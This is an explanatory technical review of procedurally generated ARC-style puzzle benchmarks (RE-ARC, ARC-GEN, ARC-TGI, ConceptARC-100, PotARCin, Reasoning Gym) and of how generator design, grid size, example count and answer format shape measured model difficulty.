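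Hodel also wrote a verifier for each task, which calculates the output from the input. A pair counts as valid only if the verifier's output matches the generator's. This catches many mistakes, but Hodel wrote both programs from his own interpretation of the rule, so their outputs can match even when other people would not interpret the rule that way. He aimed for examples that most people could solve within three guesses after seeing only the original task, but says he cannot guarantee this. Six of his verifiers fail on one original example each. For five other tasks, either the originals contained bugs or he changed the rule slightly.

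### Difficulty bounds and difficulty scores

A user can ask RE-ARC for easier or harder examples by passing two numbers between 0 and 1. These bounds restrict every random draw in which a larger value should make the example harder, such as the number of rows, colours or objects. If a grid can have 1 to 30 rows, bounds of 1/3 and 1 limit it to between 10 and 30. If it can have two to five objects, bounds of 0 and 1/2 limit it to two or three.

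The method fails because the quantities depend on one another. A grid may not have room for both the maximum number of objects and the maximum object size, and very narrow bounds may leave no possible value. Hodel therefore suggests two ways to score examples after generating them. The first, RNG-Difficulty, is the average of the random numbers that the function drew while making the example. He calls it "heavily flawed". Numbers drawn for failed attempts to place an object still count, and the number that sets how many objects there are has the same weight as one that sets the size of a single object.

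His other score, PSO-Difficulty, uses the finished grids:

(*P*/1800 + *S*/10 + *O*/*P*)/3,

where *P* is the number of cells, *S* the number of colours and *O* the number of objects, meaning connected patches of one colour. It has odd consequences too. In a pair of full-size checkerboards, every cell is its own object, so the score is (1 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.73, near the top of the scale, even if the rule only swaps the two colours. Neither score takes the rule into account. They may help to sort the examples from one generator, but they cannot show which of two generators is harder.

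### ARC-GEN and ARC-TGI

*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) covers the same 400 tasks but stays close to the original examples. In one task, the input has three pink rectangles, some with holes, on a 15×15 cyan background. The output gives each rectangle a green border and fills the holes with yellow. RE-ARC varies the number of rectangles, the colours and the grid size, while ARC-GEN keeps all three fixed unless the user asks for a variation. Each ARC-GEN generator must also reproduce every original example of its task when given the right parameters. This prevents a generator from being too narrow, for instance by leaving out rectangles with holes.

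The two approaches produce very different tests. Moffitt took solution programs from BARC, an earlier system that trains ARC solvers on synthetic puzzles, and ran them on examples from both collections. Their success rate was 100% on ARC-GEN and 3.7% on RE-ARC. So a program can be correct for grids like the originals and still fail nearly always on Hodel's wider range of grids.

ARC-TGI, the third collection, has 461 generators: 215 for tasks from the original ARC, 66 for ARC-AGI-2 and 180 for Mini-ARC, a simpler set on 5×5 grids. Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues (2026, *ARC-TGI*) designed it to produce a whole puzzle at a time, because pairs that are each valid may not reveal the rule together. In one generator, the rule treats 3×3 objects differently from 5×5 objects, so the generator discards any puzzle whose examples do not include both sizes. Otherwise, a solver could not know what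 to do with the missing size. Other checks reject colours that appear only in the test grid and rules that a solver could satisfy by copying the input.

People refined the generators over 14 months by inspecting many samples. Language models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 produced working code on the first attempt in 40% of cases, rising to 65% after several prompts. In the other 35%, people wrote part of the code themselves.

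### How a bad generator makes a rule look hard

The simplest fault is a wrong stored answer. If 10% of a generator's answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%. Moffitt reports that nearly a third of BARC's original generators gave incorrect results.

Ambiguous examples cause similar problems and are harder to spot, because each pair is correct by itself. Suppose each grid in the two-size task contained objects of only one size, chosen by coin toss. In one out of eight puzzles with three examples, none of the examples would show the size needed for the test. A model would fail some of those puzzles however well it reasoned.

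An over-broad generator can lower a model's score even when its puzzles have clear examples and correct answers, because larger grids leave more room for error. With the same rule, a model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently, completes 80% of 15×15 grids but only 41% of 30×30 grids. A researcher comparing a RE-ARC generator that often produces large grids with one that rarely does could therefore mistake the effect of grid size for a difference between the rules.

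These faults also distort comparisons between models. Every model fails when the answer key is wrong, so a few broken generators rank among the hardest for every model and make the models' difficulty rankings agree more than they should. Beger and colleagues sensibly have someone other than a generator's author inspect at least 50 of its examples before they accept it. If none of the 50 is faulty, the true share of faulty examples is probably below 6%, which is too small to make an easy rule look hard.

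### A largely shared order among twelve models

Lehmann and colleagues drew 50 puzzles from each of 200 ARC-TGI generators, removed about 400 that were too long, and gave the rest to eleven open models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier. Sonnet 4.5 solved 50% of the puzzles on average. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, solved 21%, and the weakest, Mixtral, solved less than 1%.

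Qwen3-30B solved at least one puzzle from 148 generators, but scored above 50% on only 35 and above 80% on only 16. The generators it found easy were mostly easy for the other models too. Lehmann and colleagues describe difficulty as strongly shared across models, though they support this with charts and give no rank correlation. Part of the agreement must also come from the weaker open models solving nothing from most generators. Comparing Qwen3-30B with Sonnet 4.5 is more informative because both models' scores are more spread out. The generators ranked similarly for both, with some reversals, and the much weaker Qwen3-30B outscored Sonnet 4.5 on a few.

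Difficulty also seemed to carry over from the original tasks. Of the 52 generators from which Qwen3-30B solved nothing, 49 correspond to original tasks that it also failed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the model would fail about 41 of 52 randomly chosen original tasks if it solved about a fifth of them, as it did with the generated puzzles.

The best systems now score above 96% on the original ARC tasks, so current leading models would probably score near the maximum on many of the generators that separated Sonnet 4.5 from Qwen3-30B.

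### Three small models, generator by generator

Nishat and colleagues examined ARC-TGI profiles in more detail in October 2026. They trained three small models on puzzles from the collection, in more than 1,000 training and evaluation runs:

- Qwen3-1.7B is a decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, which handles the prompt and the answer as one continuous text.
- T5Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters, is an encoder-decoder model. One part of it processes the entire prompt before the other part starts to write.
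- Qwen1.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 14.3 billion parameters but uses only 2.7 billion of them at each step.

The researchers then tested each model on up to 30 new puzzles from each of 191 generators that it had trained on. The decoder-only model scored above 80% on about 50 generators, the mixture-of-experts model on about 25 and the encoder-decoder model on about 10. Scores on many generators stayed near zero, even though the models had trained on the same rules.

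Chance explains little of this unevenness. The decoder-only model's success rates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across generators, while the standard error of a rate measured on 30 puzzles is at most 9 points. If every generator supplied all 30, the reliability of the model's profile is therefore at least 0.93. The encoder-decoder model's rates had a smaller standard deviation, 22 points, partly because it failed so uniformly.

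More training data did not even out the difficulty profiles. When Nishat and colleagues raised the number of training puzzles per generator from 10 to 100, generators that were initially easy or hard often remained so, and scores on some fell. When they increased the number of training generators from 60 to 193 and tested on the same 50, the decoder-only model's average score rose from 39.3% to 51.6%, but the gain came from 19 of those 50 generators.

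### When the prompt or the grid size changes

The models' ranking depended on how many example pairs each puzzle showed. Nishat and colleagues tested this on about 5,800 puzzles from 186 generators, varying only the number of examples. Going from one example to four raised the decoder-only model's score from 36.7% to 51.9% and the mixture-of-experts model's from 20.1% to 30.6%, but lowered the encoder-decoder model's from 43.6% to 23.4%.

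The encoder-decoder model beat the decoder-only model on 106 generators when given one example, but with four examples the decoder-only model led on 142 and trailed on 21. The lead therefore switched from one model to the other on at least 62 generators. Some of these switches may be luck, since each generator supplied only about 31 puzzles, but luck cannot explain so large a shift. Extra examples may have hurt the encoder-decoder model's performance because it has a shorter context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The study cannot confirm this, because the three models also differ in their training data and in how they split text into pieces.

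The grid-size experiment kept the rules fixed. The researchers trained one copy of each model on grids of up to 15×15 and another on larger ones, with 50 puzzles from each of 123 generators. They then tested both copies at both sizes on 118 of the generators.

| Model | Training grids | Success on small grids | Success on large grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Small | 68.5% | 24.3% |
| Decoder-only | Large | 51.4% | 65.0% |
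| Mixture-of-experts | Small | 53.1% | 12.7% |
| Mixture-of-experts | Large | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| Encoder-decoder | Small | 64.4% | 5.9% |
| Encoder-decoder | Large | 45.0% | 33.9% |

After training on small grids, the decoder-only model solved 68.5% of small puzzles but only 24.3% of large ones. The longer answers that large grids require could account for most of the drop. If the small grids were 10×10 and the large ones 20×20, the large ones would have four times as many cells, and the same error rate per cell would reduce 68.5% to 68.5%⁴, or 22%. The same calculation predicts 17% for the encoder-decoder model, but it solved only 5.9%, so something besides length must have lowered its score.

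Length does not fully explain difficulty for the decoder-only model either, because difficulty also depends partly on the grid sizes used in training. The copy trained on large grids solved 65.0% of the large puzzles and did worse on the small ones. A generator that mostly makes large grids will therefore appear hard for a model trained only on small ones, almost regardless of the generator's rule.

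Scores also depend on the form of the answer. When the models had to write a Python program for the rule instead of the output grid, the mixture-of-experts model's score rose from 33.7% to 59.0%, overtaking the decoder-only model's, which rose from 44.3% to 52.3%.

These results are evidence against a single difficulty ranking of rules that holds under all conditions, but they do not show that models disagree about difficulty under the same conditions. The number of examples changed which model was better on most generators, but each model's own order of generators from easy to hard could have stayed the same. For example, if the encoder-decoder model lost the same number of logits on every generator, it could lose its lead without any change in its order of generators. The stable groups of easy and hard generators during training suggest that part of the order persists.

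The twelve models that shared a difficulty order all received the same puzzles in the same format, without special training on them. Training can change a model's difficulty profile considerably. When Lehmann and colleagues trained three models on ARC-TGI puzzles, two improved on 127 generators each and declined on about 20. The third, Qwen3-8B, improved on 47 and declined on 56.

Nishat and colleagues tested only one model of each design and did not repeat training with different random seeds, so they present the differences as profiles of these three models rather than effects of architecture. The skills also transferred poorly to the original ARC evaluation tasks, which have different rules. The decoder-only model never scored above 3.5% on them.

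### ViTARC: one model per rule

In an earlier experiment, *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate small network on each of the 400 RE-ARC generators, with about a million input-output pairs per generator. Each network had only one rule to learn, so it did not need to work out the rule from examples at test time. The networks are now outdated as puzzle solvers, but their results show how hard each rule is to learn from plentiful data.

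The basic version was a vision transformer, a network designed for images, which received each grid as a sequence of cells. It solved 18% of the test grids. A second version marked the ends of rows and the edges of the grid, and gave each cell two-dimensional coordinates. Trained on the same amount of data from the same generators, it solved 66%. The final version, ViTARC, also encoded the distances between cells and which object each cell belongs to, and solved 75%. It solved at least 95% of the test grids for more than half the tasks.

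The improvement varied widely between tasks. Dozens went from 0% to nearly 100%, but a few got worse. Task 794b24be fell from 98% to 24% in the second version and stayed at 23% in the third. Task 995c5fa3 fell from 100% to 0% and then recovered completely. Li and colleagues used a single fixed random seed, so some of these swings may reflect an unlucky training run. Still, the rule alone cannot explain why a task is almost impossible in one version and trivial in another. Much of the difficulty comes from how the grid is presented to the network.

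The amount of training mattered just as much. For ten randomly chosen tasks, ViTARC averaged 0.5% after training on 500,000 pairs and 73% after a million. A network that scores zero after a million pairs may therefore be unable to learn the task, or may only need more training.

### A taxonomy that claims to predict the results

Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, argue that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, have built-in limits on certain kinds of rule. They sorted the 400 RE-ARC tasks into nine categories, such as "color transform", "spatial topology" and "packing", and rated how well each category suits the transformer design. They reasoned that a standard transformer performs a fixed number of processing steps, so it should handle recolouring easily but struggle with repeated updates or search.

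Ingram and Merritt then applied the ratings to ViTARC's published results. The categories with the lowest rating, packing and iterative rules, averaged 51.9%, against 77.7% for colour transforms. This gap is very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001), so the categories are related to how hard tasks are for ViTARC.

By the paper's counts, the comparison involves about 33 tasks in the low group and 99 in the high group, and the gap between them is 0.73 standard deviations, so the category explains only about 9% of the variation in success among those tasks. The ratings also differ between the paper's tables. Iterative rules are "Very Low" in one table and "Low" in another, and set operations are "Low" in one and "Medium" in another.

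A larger problem is that the categories are based on Hodel's generator code, which need not resemble the reasoning needed to solve a puzzle, especially since some of his functions start from the output and work backwards. A program assigned the categories by checking which functions appear in the last lines of that code. Its 97.5% accuracy measures agreement with Ingram and Merritt's own labels. The program could not classify 14 tasks, so Ingram and Merritt placed them by hand. They put task 995c5fa3, which ViTARC solves every time, under "packing", although they describe its rule as matching shapes to colours, which requires no search.

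To check whether the categories are also visible in the grids, they trained an image classifier to predict them. It was right 36.25% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing and about 25% for always guessing the largest category, spatial topology. The classifier scored 95.24% on spatial topology. With 80 test tasks, these figures fit 20 correct out of 21 for that category and only 9 out of 59 for everything else.

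Another test used ARC-AGI-2, where Ingram and Merritt's own model failed 118 of the 120 tasks, including 30 of the 31 colour transforms. The classifier had put 82 of the 120 tasks (68.3%) in categories with low ratings, so about that share of the failures had to fall in those categories. Ingram and Merritt report a share of 68.6%, which matches the prediction but is weak evidence for it.

That model has 1.7 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the small language models of Nishat and colleagues. Ingram and Merritt adapted it separately to each of 302 tasks, using 400 examples per task. On 210 of them, it got more than 80% of cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids. They interpret this "Compositional Gap" as a sign that the model has learned the local patterns but cannot assemble them. However, exact-match scoring can produce such a gap by itself. A model with 98% accuracy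 per cell completes only 13% of 10×10 grids if its errors are independent. Many ARC rules also leave most cells unchanged, so a model can get most cells right by copying the input.

ViTARC's results on the same tasks provide a direct check. The table lists the ten tasks that Ingram and Merritt present as extreme cases of the gap, and task 694f12f3, which they call a "smoking gun" for an architectural ceiling.

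| Task | Ingram and Merritt: cells right | Ingram and Merritt: grids right | ViTARC: grids right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a8d7556c | 98.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ed36ccf7 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 100% |
| a699fb00 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ce22a75a | 98.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| dae9d2b5 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 97% |
| 694f12f3 | 99.3% | 17.8% | 94% |
| d9f24cd1 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 74% |
| 63613498 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 16% |
| 623ea044 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4% |
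| 447fd412 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 3% |
| c8cbb738 | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

ViTARC is also a transformer, and only slightly larger, at 2.8 million parameters. It solves six of the eleven tasks almost perfectly, so the ceiling on those six came from one small model and its training. The other tasks may be hard for small transformers in general. Ingram and Merritt's strongest remaining example is 137eaa0f, a packing task on which every version of ViTARC scored 0%. But given the jump from 0.5% to 73% between half a million and a million examples, more training might still raise that score.

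Even a firm limit on ViTARC would not apply to every architecture. Ingram and Merritt restrict their claim to standard transformers without recurrence, and accept that outside procedures such as program search can overcome the limit. Today's reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, which lets them repeat an operation in a way that a single pass cannot. Testing whether a category such as "iterative" is hard for these models would also require many separate rules of that type, and RE-ARC has only five.

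## ConceptARC-100: sixteen concepts with a hundred tasks each

Each generator in RE-ARC and ARC-TGI covers one rule. Testing a broader claim, such as that AI models are bad at counting, takes many different rules that all involve counting. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) tried this approach on a small scale. A program that had solved 19% of the original ARC test tasks solved 29% of new tasks about top and bottom, but only 8% of new tasks about boundaries.

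*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) extended the idea to 16 concepts, including "Center", "Inside and Outside" and "Count". It has ten handmade tasks for each concept, and each task has three test grids. People had three attempts at each grid and averaged 91%, scoring at least 83% on every concept. The winning program from a 2020 ARC competition averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%.

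Those rates are rough, because each concept has only 30 grids from ten rules. If grids from the same rule had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 30 would give only as much information as 15 independent grids, and a 50% score would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Moskvichev and colleagues planned a larger set, but they doubted that a program could write interesting variations on a concept unless it already understood the concept.

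### Building a task from a layout, a selector and an action

*ConceptARC at Scale*, from November 2026, avoids this problem because people wrote the concepts into the program. Its generator builds each task from a layout, a selector and an action. The layout is the starting arrangement, such as a hollow yellow rectangle among scattered red cells. The selector picks what will change, such as the objects inside the rectangle. The action then changes it, for instance by turning the selected objects green. This example is an "Inside and Outside" task. If the selector picks objects above a reference object instead, the result is an "Above and Below" task.

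Each concept restricts which parts can be combined. The eight "predicate" concepts, such as "Above and Below", mainly restrict the selector, while the eight "action" concepts, such as "Count" and "Extend to Boundary", mainly restrict the action. The parts must also fit together, so a selector for objects inside a container needs a layout with a container.

Each finished task is a program that generates puzzles for one rule. ConceptARC-100 contains 1,600 of these tasks, 100 for each concept, and each task has three examples and ten test grids. A concept's success rate is therefore an average over 100 rules and depends on which rules were generated. Each program also checks that its examples vary in the properties that matter, such as the shape, orientation or number of objects, so that a solver has enough evidence to find the rule.

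People reviewed every task by hand and found that 6.2% of the initial tasks, about 99, either applied their rule inconsistently or had examples that left it ambiguous. The researchers corrected these. A second audit passed 1,596 of the 1,600 tasks, and the researchers then revised the other four. An annotator who had not seen the intended labels chose the right concept for 96.75% of the tasks. Faulty puzzles should therefore have little effect on the profile.

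### The profile

Eight open-weight reasoning models each attempted all 16,000 test grids three times, with different random seeds. They received the grids as text and gave one answer per attempt, which had to match the correct grid exactly. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, with an average of 63.5%. Its success rate ranged from 83% on the concept "Center" to 33% on "Count".

The researchers also trained two small networks from scratch on each task's three examples and tested them on its ten test grids. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and passes a grid through the same two layers many times. VARC has 18 million parameters and processes the grid as an image. Both networks learn a separate list of numbers for each task, called a task embedding, which is meant to encode the task's rule.

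The table gives success rates for six of the concepts, with each concept's rank among all 16 in brackets. Rank 1 is the easiest, and tied concepts share the average of their ranks.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-8B | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3% (1) | 80.0% (1) | 5.8% (4) | 4.0% (13) |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 66.2% (10) | 73.6% (4) | 5.2% (5.5) | 15.3% (1) |
| Inside and Outside | 58.0% (13) | 61.3% (7) | 2.8% (10) | 13.6% (3) |
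| Order | 40.3% (14) | 28.3% (15) | 0.2% (16) | 0.0% (16) |
| Same and Different | 36.3% (15) | 44.1% (14) | 3.3% (9) | 7.1% (8) |
| Count | 33.3% (16) | 27.5% (16) | 2.5% (11) | 5.9% (9) |
| **Average of all 16** | **63.5%** | **58.0%** | **4.0%** | **7.4%** |

In "Order" tasks, the solver ranks objects by a property such as height or size, and in "Same and Different" tasks it often compares shapes or colours. These two concepts and "Count" take the last three places for seven of the eight reasoning models, and "Center" comes first for the same seven. The exception is Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the eight.

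### How closely the rankings agree

The rank correlations with Qwen3.5-27B below do not come from the paper. They are a fresh calculation from its published success rates.

For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the ranks in the six rows above differ by 0, 6, 6, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 74. The other ten concepts contribute 32, which brings the total to 106. Spearman's formula then gives

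*r* = 1 − (6 × 106)/(16 × 255) = 1 − 636/4,080 = 0.84.

The same steps give the other correlations.

| Model | Average score | Sum of squared rank differences | Rank correlation with Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4% | 48 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.9% | 50 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.1% | 94 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0% | 106 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 7.1% | 132 | 0.81 |
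| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 192.5 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 308.5 | 0.55 |
| VARC | 17.6% | 390 | 0.43 |
| TRM | 7.4% | 554 | 0.19 |

The order of difficulty of the concepts is much the same across the stronger reasoning models, even though the models come from different companies. The order for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B matches that for Qwen3.5-27B as closely as the order for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B does. The three hardest concepts account for only part of this similarity. Without them, the correlation is still 0.88 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.71 for Gemma-4-31B.

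Qwen3-8B solves so few tasks that its ranking of concepts by difficulty means little. Twelve of its 16 success rates lie between 1.7% and 5.8%, so a few lucky answers could move a concept several places. It also had a smaller reasoning limit than the newer models, about 20,000 tokens compared with 49,000.

TRM's low average does not explain its result, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored slightly lower and still has a correlation of 0.81. Different concepts seem to be hard for the two networks trained from scratch. The clearest example is "Center", which ranks thirteenth for TRM. Without the three concepts that are hardest for the reasoning models, TRM's correlation with Qwen3.5-27B falls to about zero.

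According to *ConceptARC at Scale*, the performance of both small networks, VARC and TRM, "broadly follows" the trends among the reasoning models. That is a reasonable description for Gemma-4-31B, whose ranking has a correlation of 0.70 with VARC's and 0.53 with TRM's, but it overstates how closely TRM follows the best model. The small networks agree fairly well with each other, with a reported correlation of 0.74, although the paper's published averages give 0.71.

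All of these figures are based on only 16 concepts. The 95% interval is about −0.34 to 0.62 for TRM's 0.19 and about 0.60 to 0.94 for Gemma's 0.84. TRM's results probably agree less with Qwen3.5-27B's than Gemma's do, but moderate agreement is still possible.

### The same concepts in different tasks

The reasoning models were also tested on the original ConceptARC, where Qwen3.5-27B averaged 86.7%. It solved 91% of the "Count" grids there, compared with 33% in the new set, and 96% of the "Same and Different" grids, compared with 36%. Gemma-4-31B scored 92% on "Count" in the original and 28% in the new set, and its score on "Same and Different" fell from 84% to 44%.

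The original tasks have been public since 2023, and the researchers cannot rule out that the models trained on them. They judge the new tasks to be no harder than the old ones, so they see the lower scores as possible further evidence of such training. But training on the old tasks should have helped with all 16 concepts. Qwen3.5-27B's average dropped by 23 points between the two sets, while its scores on these two concepts dropped by almost 60, so the tasks themselves have probably changed too.

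For "Count", the likely change is in the form of the answer. In the original tasks, the answer is usually a separate bar whose length gives the count, while in the new ones it is coloured bars or stripes drawn over the input grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, noticed that the size of the answer seemed to matter a lot in the original set. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, solved 80% of the "Count" grids, where the answer is often a single row or column, but only 47% of the "Clean Up" grids, where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the picture.

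When the 16 concepts are ranked by Qwen3.5-27B's success rate, the ranking on the old tasks has a correlation of only about 0.27 with the ranking on the new ones. Much of that disagreement could be noise, since the rates on the old tasks all lie between 73% and 98% and each comes from only ten rules. But the drops on "Count" and "Same and Different" are too large to be explained by noise. A claim that counting is hard for a model therefore needs to specify which counting tasks it refers to.

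### One right grid or all ten

Each task has ten test grids, so the researchers could also check whether a model solved the same task consistently. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93.2% of tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. Its average score of 63.5% does not show this gap.

If each grid had an independent 63.5% chance of being solved, the model would get all ten right in only 1% of tasks. If it applied each rule either perfectly or not at all, that figure would be 63.5%. The real figure is in between, so the model applies some rules much more reliably than others but seldom applies one without error.

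Under the all-ten criterion, a model that understood every rule and wrote out each grid correctly 95% of the time would complete only 60% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-27B completed 23%, but it could have worked out the rules for considerably more. The one-grid criterion can overestimate how many rules a model has worked out, since a partial rule may be enough to solve an easy test grid.

Unsolvable grids are not the main reason for the low figure. In at least 68.9% of tasks, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model, and the second audit found almost no faults.

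For Qwen3.5-27B, changing the random seed moved a concept's rate by about one point, but every seed used the same 100 rules. The shares of tasks with all ten grids right and with none right are consistent with an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.4 between grids from the same task. At that correlation, 1,000 grids are worth about 217 independent ones, and the standard error of a concept's rate is about three points. That is too large to rank "Clean Up" (59.4%), "Copy" (58.4%) and "Inside and Outside" (58.0%), but "Center" is certainly easier than "Count".

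### Right grids without the right rule

A model can also produce the right grid with an unintended rule. In one original ConceptARC task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of the input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by code number and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct. Beger, Yi and colleagues classified such rules by hand in their 2025 study of the benchmark. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. They could not classify a further 19% of the people's rules, so the actual gap may be smaller.

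PotARCin, the 2026 benchmark in which GPT-5.4 passed different tasks from run to run, tests this without relying on a model's own description of its rule. For each of the 400 public ARC training tasks, it asks the model to do five things besides solving the usual test grid:

- write the rule as a Python program, which then has to work on many new grids
- decide which of five grid pairs follow the rule, with no mistakes
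- make up a new pair that follows the rule
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

Beger and colleagues tested five models, mostly at low reasoning effort. The table omits the results for making up and repairing pairs, but the last column counts only cases where a model succeeded at all five exercises, including these two.

| Model | Right grid | Writes the rule | Recognizes the rule | Inverts the rule | All five |
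|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 88.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 71.5% | 91.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 42.4% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 85.8% | 38.6% |

The models' ranking depends on the criterion. Gemini and Claude are nearly level on the usual test, but Gemini leads by about 21 points when a model must do all five things. Kimi produces the fewest correct grids but passes nearly twice as many tasks as MiniMax. Comparing the columns is harder, because a program has to work on about 300 grids while an inverted rule has to work on only one.

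Some of the drop from the first column to the last is expected, because any model will pass all five questions less often than it passes any one of them. If GPT-5.4's successes on the five questions were independent, it would pass 34% of tasks. It passed 47%, so its failures tend to fall on the same tasks. Beger and colleagues also compared two ways of asking five questions about a task, using 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had already passed. Asking about five different skills exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking about a single skill five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant but modest.

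Beger and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model had written a correct program but then answered another question about the same rule wrongly. On the ARC tasks, the program was consistent with these wrong answers only 21% of the time, which they take as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The percentage adds little, because a correct program will nearly always be inconsistent with a wrong answer. The frequency of the errors is more useful. In the 639 cases where GPT-5.4 had written a correct program, it still failed to invert the rule in 80 (12.5%) and failed to make up a valid new pair in 113 (17.7%).

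The ARC training tasks are public, and some of the models have reportedly trained on them, so Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new tasks. On those, Claude produced the right grid 64% of the time but passed all five tests on only 8% of tasks. It scored highest of the five models on both measures.

### Eight times as many examples

VARC averaged 17.6% on ConceptARC-100, possibly because an 18-million-parameter network is too small for these rules, or because three examples are too few to learn them from. To find out which, the researchers used the task programs to produce 24 examples for each task instead of three and trained VARC again. Its score on the same test grids rose to 77.4%, and the share of tasks with all ten grids right rose from 2% to 58.3%.

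The retrained VARC beat every reasoning model in the study, though under easier conditions. It had trained on these 1,600 rules, while the reasoning models were given only three examples of each rule in the prompt. Still, VARC was far more consistent. It solved 77% of grids and completed 58% of tasks, compared with 63% and 23% for Qwen3.5-27B.

A shortage of examples can therefore make a concept look nearly impossible for a network trained from scratch. VARC's original score of 0.1% on "Order" is not good evidence that the network cannot learn to put things in order. TRM's low scores are not good evidence of what it cannot learn either, because they come from the same three examples per task. Part of the difference between its profile and those of the reasoning models may reflect which rules a network can learn from three examples.

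### Models group tasks by operation

People chose the 16 concepts. To test whether the models group the tasks in the same way, the researchers recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the third example in each task. This activity gives each task a position in a high-dimensional space. The researchers then compared a task with two others, one with the same label and one with a different label, and checked whether the one with the same label was closer. It would be closer 50% of the time by chance.

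Labels for the action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, gave the clearest grouping. In the layer where this grouping was strongest, tasks with the same action were closer together than tasks with different actions 73.4% of the time. The figures for the other labels in that layer were 64.5% for the concept, 62.5% for the layout and 57.7% for the selector. Tasks with the same action may simply look alike, so the researchers repeated the test on tasks with similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The figure for the action fell only to 71.6%. VARC's task embeddings showed the same pattern more strongly, with 86.2% for the action and 70.8% for the concept.

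This is a correlation, and nobody has yet altered these internal positions to see whether the model's answers change. But it suggests that the 16 concepts may not be the best way to divide the tasks. For a model, an "Inside and Outside" task that recolours objects may have more in common with an "Above and Below" task that recolours objects than with an "Inside and Outside" task that moves them. ConceptARC-100 records the action used in every task, so a researcher could check whether success rates differ more between actions than between concepts.

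A network may also solve a task without forming a usable record of its rule. VARC normally adapts to an unfamiliar task by adjusting both its task embedding and the rest of the network. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the embedding at random values hardly lowered VARC's scores, so adjusting the rest of the network was nearly enough. They then froze the rest of the network and adjusted only the embedding. From these embeddings, a simple classifier could identify the concept of an original ConceptARC task 60.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for embeddings from the usual method and 6.2% by chance. VARC had already trained on those tasks, but on a simpler set with 15 known rules, the classifier identified the rule behind every new task. Adjusting the embedding alone solved 17% of the public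 ARC evaluation tasks, and adjusting the rest of the network afterwards solved more.

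## Reasoning Gym and NOLLI: how difficulty settings shape the ranking

The puzzles in ARC-TGI and ConceptARC-100 all share one format, so their generators work within the same limits on grid size and colours. It is harder to compare the difficulty of Sudokus and sorting exercises, because no list length obviously matches a given Sudoku. Someone has to choose the settings for each generator, and different choices can reverse the ranking of the same two generators.

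### Reasoning Gym at easy and hard settings

Reasoning Gym, which Stojanovski and colleagues released in 2025, is a library of more than 100 generators in ten categories, including algebra, graphs, logic and games. They built it mainly for training, but they also tested existing models on it, using easy and hard settings that they chose by hand for each generator.

Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% overall at the hard settings, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and Grok 3 Mini 55.1%. Two non-reasoning models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.5% and 40.3%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

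The models did relatively well on algebra, arithmetic and geometry. Even the best scored below 50% on games and "cognition". The cognition category includes ARC-style grids, rotations of a coloured cube, and words drawn in large letters made of symbols. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute the low scores to spatial layouts written out as text.

Reasoning Gym singles out three generators on which o3-mini did badly at the hard settings. They are Rush Hour (sliding cars out of a traffic jam), a scrambled Rubik's cube, and "rotten oranges" (rot spreading across a grid).

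Scores fell steeply between the easy and hard settings. The table lists the four categories with the largest drops for o3-mini.

| Category | Number of generators | o3-mini, change in points | DeepSeek-R1, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | −71.9 | −61.8 |
| Graphs | 6 | −33.8 | −29.6 |
| Geometry | 4 | −33.1 | −11.8 |
| Algorithms | 32 | −25.6 | −27.9 |

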